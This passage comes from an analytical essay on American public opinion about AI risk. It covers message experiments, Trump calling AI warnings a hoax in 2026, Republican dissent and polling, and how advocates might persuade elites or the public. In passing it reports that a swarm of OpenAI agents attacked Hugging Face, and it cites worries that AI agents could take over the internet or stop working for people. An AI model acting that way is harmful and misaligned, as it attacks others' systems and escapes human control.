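Each speaker has only one quotation, and the quotations differ in almost every respect. The pope asked developers to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work," which even an AI enthusiast could accept. Andreessen's quotation combined extravagant praise with the claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. Voters might have preferred a milder sentence from Andreessen to a harsher one from the pope. The figures therefore show which of the five statements voters liked, but not whether Leo XIV is more persuasive than Andreessen.

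Showing the names could change the order considerably. Nicholson's experiment on out-party cues suggests that Hawley's complaint that AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" might appeal to many Democrats until they learned that a conservative Republican wrote it. A simple extension would show each quotation to some people with its author's name and to others without it. The difference in agreement between the two groups would be the effect of the name.

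### When expert opinion lowers concern

People who want the public to take extinction risk seriously often point out that leading experts are worried. The research group AI Impacts tested this argument and nine others in four informal polls. The polls covered about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, then read one argument and estimated it again.

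The argument from expert opinion did worst, and some people lowered their estimates after reading it. The most likely reason is that the text suggested experts put the risk at around 5%. Participants had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so the experts' figure was reassuring to many of them. If so, the expert cue worked, because people moved toward the experts' less worried view.

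With 500 people split across eleven texts, each text had only about 45 readers, so the exact ranking is unreliable. But the explanation is plausible, and it matters in practice because one survey of AI researchers can supply very different cues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that on one question in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher put the risk at 5% and the average was 16.2%. Two listeners could easily change their views in opposite directions if one hears "5%" and the other hears that up to half of the researchers in the same survey saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

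The other arguments did little better. In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. Estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average. In an earlier round of 40 people, which listed counterarguments beneath each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

The eleventh text, a control, was framed as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but contained only the claim that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Many studies of political messages, including some on AI, only ask people which message is most convincing. This result suggests that the answers may be a poor guide to which message would change anyone's mind.

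### An optimistic or pessimistic politician

Battiston and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on messages, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Only 24% of the control group correctly answered that chatbots work by prediction, rather than by following fixed rules or imitating the human brain.

A control group of 3,304 people read no political statement. Everyone else read three paragraphs presented as the words of a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician said automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote them. In the pessimistic version, the politician said these technologies would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain, mentioned both possibilities and promised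 both kinds of policy.

Participants next said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. They could also choose one or none of three Change.org petitions matching the three statements. The first row of the table gives the control group's answers, and the other rows give the change in percentage points among people who read each statement.

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Would sign any petition | Optimistic petition | Balanced petition | Pessimistic petition |
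|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% | 12% | 16% | 17% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −1.3 | +0.6 | −2.3 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −3.4 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points but had no clear effect on willingness to sign a petition. Willingness rose by 0.8 points, with a margin of error running from a fall of nearly 2 points to a rise of just over 3, so the experiment may have missed a small effect. Among the petition results, only the falls of 2.3 points or more are statistically distinguishable from zero.

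The paper's title is too broad in saying that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people, because only the optimistic and balanced statements had this effect. The optimistic statement mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, as expected if it reassured people who were worried about their jobs. The balanced statement made people want more government action but less willing to ask for it. It mainly reduced support for the optimistic petition, perhaps because hearing that the future is uncertain made a confident demand less attractive, though the experiment can't confirm this.

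The effects also varied by country more than the paper's summary suggests. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but by only 2.7 in Germany, where the rise could be due to chance. The optimistic statement lowered demand by 5.7 points in the United States and had no effect in Italy. Willingness to sign fell clearly only in the United States, where it dropped 5.1 points after either the optimistic or the balanced statement. The gap between Germany and Italy on the pessimistic statement is larger than chance would usually produce, although Battiston and colleagues describe the three countries as similar.

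About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did so when the survey gave them a link at the end. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they could not tell whether any statement affected signing.

Participants changed their views most when a statement contradicted what they had believed earlier. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had begun as pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had begun as optimists. If people mainly defended their existing opinions, the opposite should have happened. The result still fits Zaller's resistance axiom, because the politician was fictitious and participants had no familiar figure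 to side with or against. The same words from Trump or Bernie Sanders might have met much more resistance. No group read the statements without a politician attached, so the experiment can't show whether the attribution made a difference.

The statements had less effect on support for specific policies. Reading any of them, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulating or breaking up large technology companies, for redistribution and for education. Perhaps thinking about AI for a few minutes made people want the government to act. Battiston and colleagues also cite earlier work by Sophie Borwein and others, in which promises to protect workers won politicians less support when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring. That may be one reason few party leaders have made AI central to their campaigns.

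### Which risks people say would move them

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about the dangers of AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

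Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but participants aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants.

The results are good evidence that Americans find a threat to jobs or children more compelling than a threat to humanity, at least as the researchers worded the messages. They are much weaker evidence about whether the messages change people's minds, because the method only ranks messages against each other and there was no control group. Even the message in last place might raise concern about AI. A jobs message may win because most Americans already expect AI to cost jobs, in which case it might only repeat what they believe. The music argument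 in the AI Impacts polls is a reason not to assume that a compelling message is effective.

Three messages are also a small sample of any theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the theme's average. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Different wording might likewise have improved the score for existential risk.

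Trippenbach and colleagues work for organizations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, and they recommend building public pressure around jobs and children. Their own focus groups give a reason for caution about jobs, because participants cared deeply about losing work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. This could help explain why the pessimistic statement in the three-country experiment, which was also about jobs, increased demand for intervention without making people more willing to sign a petition.

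### How the effects compare

The experiments measured different outcomes, so their results can't go on a single scale. But in the table, effects seem to shrink as the outcome gets closer to political action.

| Experiment | What changed | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Negative text instead of none | Belief about AI's environmental impact | 15% of the scale |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Negative text instead of none | Support for environmental regulation of AI companies | 3% of the scale |
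| Brodeur and colleagues | Scientist instead of news outlet | Belief about AI's environmental impact | 1% of the scale or less, no clear difference |
| Battiston and colleagues | Pessimistic statement instead of none | Wanting politicians to intervene | 6.7 points |
| Battiston and colleagues | Pessimistic statement instead of none | Willingness to sign a petition | No clear effect |
| AI Impacts | Before and after reading one argument | Estimated risk of extinction or disempowerment | About 1.3 points |

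The environmental experiment shows most clearly that the effect on policy support was smaller than the effect on beliefs, because the same people answered both questions. A few sentences about electricity use greatly changed their beliefs about AI's effect on the environment. The change in their support for regulation was about a fifth as large, and it was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers could use because they had predicted the direction in advance. People already supported the regulation fairly strongly, and a policy opinion depends on many considerations besides one new fact.

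On other issues, a typical party cue moves policy opinions by about 8% of the scale, nearly three times as much as the negative text moved support for regulation. The comparison is rough because the policies and participants were different. But if party cues work about as well on AI as they do on other issues, which no experiment has yet tested, a leader's endorsement could outweigh a short, unattributed argument.

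### From one exposure to lasting opinion

About two months after the three-country experiment, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again. Participants who had read different statements no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they preferred. The researchers note that Trump had been elected and Germany's government had collapsed in the meantime. A simpler explanation is that people forgot the three paragraphs they had read from a fictional politician. The effects of party cues on other issues also seem to fade within days or weeks.

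A quarter of the people who were surveyed again said they had looked for a political leader's position on automation or AI. People may exaggerate how much they follow politics, but some apparently sought out a cue. A survey experiment in which everyone reads the same text can't show which leaders people seek out, or what they do when two leaders disagree.

Experiments like these may also exaggerate the effect of a single message, because participants have to pay attention. In the three-country experiment, people had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. When Battiston and colleagues looked only at those who made few mistakes, the effects were about twice as large. Real voters pay less attention but may hear the same message many times, and no experiment on AI has tested the effect of repetition.

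A longer exposure can have a larger immediate effect. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. The event lasted about an hour and included a conversation in which the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 51% to 57%.

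The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This fits the idea that people accept an argument more readily when they don't already know the counterarguments.

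But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of those surveyed already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no control group, Soares was both speaker and researcher, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher figure after listening to him. Even at face value, the hour-long talk shifted sympathetic listeners' answers by only about 6 points, and there was no follow-up survey a month later to check whether the change lasted.

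Margalit and Raviv compared the effects of what people hear about AI with the effects of what they experience. They hired more than 1,500 workers, randomly gave each a human or an AI boss to assign their tasks, and surveyed them three times. Having an AI boss affected how well people did their jobs but not what they thought about using AI in public decisions. Information about the technology did change their attitudes, even when it conflicted with their earlier leanings or their own experience.

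That result counts against the bottom-up account and suggests that whoever supplies information about AI could have considerable influence. It may not extend to more serious experiences, since being assigned tasks by software is minor compared with losing a career to it. In work that Battiston and colleagues cite, Massimo Anelli and others showed workers videos of language models doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but these workers also learned about the threat from a source someone else had chosen.

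## Whether Republican voters followed Trump on AI

No experiment has tested a party cue on AI, so the best evidence comes from two occasions when Trump took a clear position. In 2025 he tried to stop states from making their own AI rules, and in September 2026 he called warnings about AI a hoax. Both times, polls found that large numbers of Republicans disagreed with him. But pollsters seldom asked Republicans the same question before and after he spoke, so the polls are limited evidence of whether he changed their views.

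### The fight over state AI laws

In the summer of 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to add a ten-year ban on state AI laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. POLITICO credits the defeat to another Republican, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who argued that states had to protect children and creative workers until Congress passed its own rules.

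In November the White House backed a second attempt to preempt state AI laws, through the annual defense bill. Congress left preemption out of that bill too. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

While Congress was considering the defense bill, the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov asked voters whether the bill should include a provision blocking states from regulating AI. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, with 32% unsure. The institute, which opposes preemption, announced that majorities in both parties had rejected the provision, but 43% is not a majority. Some respondents may also have opposed it because they dislike unrelated additions to a military bill.

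A second poll from the same month gives a more complicated picture. It comes from Demand Progress, a progressive group that also campaigned against preemption. The group's *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a survey of 2,257 likely voters on November 24 and 25. The survey first described a bill to stop states from regulating AI without mentioning either party. A later question explained that Republicans wanted the policy in the defense bill and Democrats did not, and gave an argument from each side.

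| Question | Republicans against blocking states | Republicans in favor | Democrats against | Democrats in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, defense bill (Trump and Harris voters) | 43% | 25% | 70% | 14% |
| Demand Progress, no party named | 47% | 41% | 57% | 30% |
| Demand Progress, parties and arguments given | 32% | 44% | 65% | 16% |

One survey asked about preemption twice, adding party labels the second time. The partisan gap in opposition grew from 10 points to 33, and Republicans went from narrowly opposing the policy to supporting it. This is probably the closest available measurement of a party cue on AI policy. But the second question also told people that AI progress was essential for national security, and its pro-preemption answer mentioned not blocking "innovation and growth." These arguments and the new wording could have produced the change without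 the party labels. The samples also differed, because about 400 people answered the first question but not the second.

Most Republicans seem to have wanted somebody to regulate AI, and those who opposed preemption were not necessarily defending the powers of the states. In a POLITICO poll reported in May 2026, 59% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to set AI rules, 24% wanted the states to do it, and only 13% wanted to leave AI to the market. Demand Progress found that 61% of Republicans worried more about too much regulation of business in general than too little, but on AI 62% worried more about too little. Republicans also preferred a single national standard that states could not add to over letting states go further, by 46% to 38%. Trump could therefore have found support for preemption by offering strong federal rules in exchange.

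The preemption fight is a weak test of whether voters follow Trump. Neither poll told Republicans where he stood, and nobody measured how many already knew. Republicans also received mixed cues, since nearly every Republican senator had voted to remove the ban that summer. The Institute for Family Studies found voters opposed by about three to one in both June and November, so the White House's efforts in between don't appear to have won over the public as a whole. But the two questions concerned different bills, and Republican opinion could have shifted without noticeably changing the national ratio.

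### Trump calls the warnings a hoax

Trump's message was much louder in September 2026. On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. In July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and Amodei worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that weekend, writing that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness." Elon Musk also called for caution.

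Trump's first response was fairly mild. On Sunday, while visiting Ireland, he acknowledged a need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces," according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

On Monday Trump wrote six posts on his social network, Truth Social. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and describing the idea that AI would destroy the world as "even wilder" than the Russia investigation or the "Global Warming Scam." He accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage, and told the audience over the speaker that the robots would not be taking over.

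*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump as rewriting a complex debate in the "partisan grammar" of his movement. Elite cue theory would predict a strong effect on Republican voters, because Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped the warnings with claims that many Republicans already rejected. He also gave people a reason to doubt the company heads' motives by asking when business leaders had ever demanded regulation that would bankrupt them. His adviser David Sacks had already been telling a similar story about a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

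Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson supported Trump (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026). A week later, Trump again dismissed the warnings about AI and promised to speed up work on "super intelligence" (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026). On September 29, he signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," which the White House presented as the start of a new era (*Fact Sheet*, 2026).

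Trump's new name is a strange choice for someone trying to calm people down, because "superintelligence" usually means the far more powerful systems that Bannon and others wanted to prohibit. Supporters who adopted the name would be using an alarming word for ordinary chatbots.

### Republicans who disagreed in public

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America." Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana described a "Terminator risk," in which AI systems become something like an independent species and stop working for people. Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina, who rarely opposes Trump, said he did not think the concerns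 were a hoax.

Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said that anyone telling the president the danger from AI was a hoax should look at what Anthropic and others had seen. In 2025, Tillis had cast the only vote to keep the ban on state AI laws, so a Republican could support Trump's policy on regulation and still reject his claim about the danger. Tillis was also about to retire, which made disagreeing with Trump less politically risky.

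Mike Johnson defended Trump by narrowing his claim of a hoax to the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years. Few voters believe anything that specific, so on this reading most Republicans could agree with Trump and still want AI companies regulated.

Seven weeks before the midterm elections, some Republican candidates had to choose whether to follow Trump on AI. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, had called for slowing AI development so that the government could catch up. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reports that his Democratic opponent used Trump's remarks to argue that Rogers would do whatever the president wanted. Rogers did not respond publicly. In Texas, Ken Paxton campaigned on protecting children from chatbots but took no position on broader warnings about AI safety.

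The size of this revolt is easy to exaggerate. There are about 270 Republicans in Congress, and the ones who spoke to MS NOW chose a channel with a mostly liberal audience. Other Republicans agreed with Trump. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes lawmakers who trusted the technology but distrusted the largest AI companies so much that they saw the warnings as a money grab. Still, a Republican who followed the news that week could find well-known members of the party on both sides. Josh Hawley had a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to create a federal testing program for advanced AI, and into October he kept up what Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) calls a "populist push" against the technology.

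Cramer's comment suggests that he had been looking at polls. If other lawmakers were too, their dissent was partly a response to voters, as the bottom-up account predicts, and only then became a cue that other voters could follow.

### What Republicans told pollsters

The fastest poll, *Trump and AI*, began surveying likely voters the day after the six posts. On AI, 73% of Republicans prioritized safety and 18% prioritized innovation, compared with 80% and 10% of Democrats. Only 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, while 77% approved of his overall job performance.

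The results were published without the name of a pollster or sponsor. Their layout and weighting closely match those of *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which would have an interest in showing that voters want safety. But Demand Progress's poll has the same layout, so the resemblance may only mean that one polling company worked for several clients. Because the sponsor is unknown, the results are worth checking against other polls.

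Among Republicans, 40% approved of Trump's AI policy, compared with his overall rating of 77%. The gap mostly reflects people without an opinion, since only 18% disapproved of the policy and 42% were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 69% approved, which is not far below his overall rating.

Later polls agree that the public as a whole remained worried:

- Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarizes a POLITICO poll published on September 16, in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.
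- Rasmussen Reports found in the following week that nearly two-thirds of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports that 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.
- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on October 7, most voters thought that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026)).
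- An AP-NORC poll published a day later found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026)).

These are national figures, and Republican opinion could have shifted a lot without changing them much. But Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Republicans make up somewhat under a third of American adults, so even if every opponent was a Republican, only about a third of Republicans could have opposed the standards two weeks after Trump's posts.

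### Before and after September 13

Very few pollsters asked the same question before and after Trump's remarks. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March.

Answers to the other repeated question moved in Trump's direction. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably between October 1 and 5, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. These shifts are close to what sampling error can produce. Republicans viewed AI more favorably than Americans overall, but the summary gives the change only for the whole country, so it doesn't show whether Trump reassured them. Navigator also found that a majority disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

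Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI was growing before he mentioned a hoax. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) came out on the day of the six posts, so its interviews took place earlier. It found that 57% thought he had handled AI poorly, up 7 points since March, and 23% thought he had handled it well. An October poll showing that most people disapprove is therefore no evidence that the September remarks backfired.

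The best available comparison for Republicans uses similar but not identical questions. In spring 2026, Fox News asked whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation, and 77% of Republicans chose protecting the public. In mid-September, 73% chose safety over innovation. If each poll included about 350 Republicans, chance alone could easily produce a 4-point difference. The September survey also let people answer "not sure," which 10% of Republicans did, while nearly everyone in the Fox News poll picked a side. That could account for the whole drop.

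A panel survey would be far better, because it would show whether individual Republicans changed their minds. A search of polls available by early December 2026 found none that surveyed the same people before and after September 13. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had already surveyed a panel twice that year, so a third wave could still partly answer the question.

### Did the cue fail?

The polls rule out a dramatic shift among Republicans toward Trump's position. If Republicans had followed Trump as closely as Cohen's students followed their parties on welfare, a majority would no longer have put safety first. No such shift happened within two days, and Quinnipiac's result on safety standards makes it very unlikely that one happened within two weeks.

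It is much harder to rule out a cue effect of ordinary size, which is about 8% of the scale in experiments on other issues. A shift that size among Republicans would be barely detectable in polls that each include a few hundred Republicans and word their questions differently. The lack of a clear change between the Fox News poll and the September survey is therefore compatible with Trump having had either no influence or about as much as party leaders usually do.

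Trump's comments also didn't match what pollsters asked. He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy humanity a hoax, but people who choose "safety" over "innovation" may be thinking of fraud, risks to children or hacking. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. A Republican could agree with Trump that AI won't destroy humanity and still want strict rules for AI companies.

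Republicans who chose safety were not necessarily rejecting Trump, because he presented himself as the guardrail, and more than a quarter of Republicans in the September survey believed he put safety first. To test whether the hoax message worked, a pollster would have needed to ask Republicans, before and after they heard it, whether warnings of an AI catastrophe were exaggerated.

### Competition with China

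Trump's cue may have worked on only some questions, most likely those about China. The administration had argued for years that regulation would let China win, and Trump repeated the argument in September. In that month's POLITICO poll, Americans were split over whether slowing down was acceptable if it meant falling behind. Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries.

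Pollsters, including Fox News in December 2025 and Napolitan News Service (2026) in March, had earlier also asked respondents to weigh caution against competition. Responses to such questions depend heavily on how the downsides of caution are described.

| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 voters chose caution, including a majority of Republicans |
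| Napolitan News Service, March 9–10, 2026 | Which is riskier: limited regulation, or strict rules that might let China lead | 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats said limited regulation |
| POLITICO, May 2026 | Safety even if China develops faster, or speed with fewer safeguards | "MAGA" Trump voters split 42% to 42%; 54% of other Trump voters chose safety |

Republicans readily chose caution on AI when the question included no downside, but support for safety fell to around half of Trump voters when they were told that China would develop AI faster as a result. The drop may have nothing to do with following Trump. Many Republicans distrust China, and mentioning a downside usually lowers support.

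The split among Trump's voters is better evidence for a cue. Those who identified with his MAGA movement were 12 points less likely to choose safety than his other voters, as we would expect if his most loyal supporters listened to him most. But they may also have been more hostile to China to begin with. The split already existed in May, so the September remarks can't have caused it. The published summary of the September poll doesn't give comparable figures, so we can't tell from it whether the split widened afterward.

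National security can also be an argument for regulation. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that favors AI rules, surveyed 750 Republican voters in May 2026 and found that 85% supported independent audits to check that advanced AI systems were secure and posed no major national security risk. Another item described Trump negotiating with China and making it accept American rules on AI. Advocates evidently think his reputation as a negotiator could win Republican support for the kind of agreement he was rejecting.

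### Too little time, or too many dissenters

The September survey began interviewing people one day after the posts. Many Republicans apparently had not heard Trump's position by then, since only 42% knew or guessed that he put innovation first. The partisan gap on climate change took years to open, so a few weeks in the fall of 2026 are too short a period to conclude that AI is an exception.

Party supporters can change their views much faster than that, as they did when Danish parties reversed their positions on welfare benefits. But those parties made concrete proposals, and voters didn't have to decide which of their own leaders to believe. In September 2026, Republicans heard several senators disagree with Trump and Vance.

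It is unclear how much dissent from Republican lawmakers limited Trump's influence on Republican opinion, since his voters give his endorsement more weight than the lawmakers'. But opposition within the party would have made it harder for him to portray concern about AI as something only Democrats felt.

Of the three explanations, the one based on lack of time and a divided party seems to fit best, mainly because so many Republicans did not know Trump's position or had no view of his AI policy. But it is also the hardest to disprove, since anyone can say that a missing effect hasn't happened yet. Repeating the September survey in 2027 would test it. If many more Republicans then know that Trump puts innovation first, and about 73% of them still choose safety, lack of time will no longer be a good explanation.

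## Whether to persuade elites first or the public first

People who want governments to take AI risk seriously disagree about whether to spend their limited time and money on politicians and experts or on ordinary voters. Research on elite cues helps with this choice, but it is mostly about how opinions change, and getting people to act on opinions they already hold may be the bigger task on AI.

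In early 2026, 65% of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In July, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and government-designed tests. Raising the 65% to 75% would achieve little if hardly any of those people voted, donated or called a senator because of AI. Getting one in fifty of the existing 65% to call a senator about AI could achieve much more.

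### What each strategy needs

The elite-first strategy has a quiet version and a public version. In the quiet version, advocates persuade officials who can act on their own authority, and voters need never hear about it. In the public version, advocates persuade elites so that those elites will persuade everyone else. This works only if:

- elites find the case for AI risk convincing
- they say so in public
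- their followers believe them
- the other party doesn't turn against the idea because of who is promoting it.

Persuading the public first takes fewer steps than persuading elites first. Voters have to care enough about AI for politicians to notice, and politicians then have to act. Voters also have to want something that would reduce the risk, and this condition is easy to overlook when they are angry about electricity bills.

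### Getting politicians to listen and speak

Politicians seem willing to listen. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 American state legislators in late 2021. Each legislator received one of six messages at random. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and the control messages only introduced the think tank. The researchers counted how many legislators clicked on a link, registered for a webinar, or attended it.

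Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34% compared with the control messages, according to the resulting paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 legislators responded to a control message, about 13 would respond to a story. Legislators of both parties were as interested in ethical harms as in economic competition.

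The experiment supports only the claim that a stranger with a good story can get a legislator's attention. Legislators who click on a link may not vote for a bill. Legislators also engaged more in states that had not yet passed any AI laws, so the same emails might get less engagement now that AI is familiar.

At least one case suggests deeper persuasion. In February 2026, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, met Senator Bernie Sanders at their institute's Berkeley offices, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. About seven months later, Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. But he had been warning about AI and jobs before the meeting, so it may only have strengthened an existing concern.

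Getting politicians to speak publicly looks harder. During the fight over preemption, Demand Progress's *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet* reported that 70% of Democratic voters and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, avoided taking a position, saying the issue had not yet reached the leadership.

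*Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) argues that neither party was willing to use voters' mistrust of AI companies before the midterms. "Terrified" is too strong, since more than a dozen Republican lawmakers contradicted Trump on AI that same month. But politicians do have reason to fear Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, which claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. Politicians who say nothing about AI avoid becoming the network's target, and they lose few votes while voters have other priorities.

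### Friendly and hostile audiences

The best-supported step is that followers believe their own side's politicians. The evidence includes the legislators' letters studied by Broockman and Butler in *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?* and the Danish party reversals. Nobody has tested this on AI with real party leaders, but there is no obvious reason AI would be an exception.

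The weakest step is avoiding a reaction from the other party. Advocates can choose whom to approach and can help that person write a speech, but they can't control how opponents respond to it. On climate change, Democratic leaders' messages seem to have made many Republicans more skeptical. In Nicholson's experiment, an opponent's endorsement reduced support for a policy, and an ally's endorsement didn't increase it.

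A backlash is not certain. Several prominent Republicans kept warning about AI in September 2026 even after Trump had blamed Democrats for the panic. But this evidence covers only a few weeks, and party divisions can take years to harden.

### Whether politicians respond to voters

The public-first strategy assumes that politicians want to follow public opinion. The best evidence for this is an experiment reported in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011). In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's governor called a special legislative session to consider new spending. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's proposals, then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents.

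Because the results went to randomly chosen legislators, the experiment shows that knowing public opinion can change votes. It also shows that many legislators had not known it beforehand. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, points out that the original analysis did not allow for legislators sharing the results with each other. If some did, colleagues who were not sent the results may have changed their votes too, and the comparison could understate the effect. A larger worry is that the experiment covered one short session in one state. Legislators may have had few fixed commitments on the spending plans, whereas a senator deciding on an AI bill may already have heard from donors, party leaders and the White House.

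Politicians can also be badly wrong about what voters want. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) used 3,765 surveys of American politicians, most of them state legislators or candidates, and compared their guesses about local opinion with estimates from a large voter survey. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, by over 20 percentage points on gun control. In districts where most people favored same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average believed constituents opposed it by three to one.

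Broockman and Skovron think this bias comes partly from who contacts politicians. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House. This is only a correlation, and the bias may have changed since the surveys ended in 2014. Later research, which Alex Furnas discusses in the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, finds that unelected elites tend to assume the public shares their views. An official who thinks AI is mostly harmless may therefore assume that voters agree, even if polls show otherwise.

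Sending politicians better polls often fails to correct their misperceptions of public opinion. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard showing what their constituents thought. Only 11% opened it in one experiment and 2.3% in another. Those who opened it were no better at judging local opinion afterward.

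This is the best objection to drawing broad lessons from New Mexico. The two results may differ because Butler and Nickerson gave legislators figures about an upcoming vote, while Kalla and Porter offered general information that legislators had to look up. If so, a national poll showing that Americans worry about AI will have little influence, and a page of district results on a pending AI bill, handed to a legislator the week before the vote, is more likely to sway a vote.

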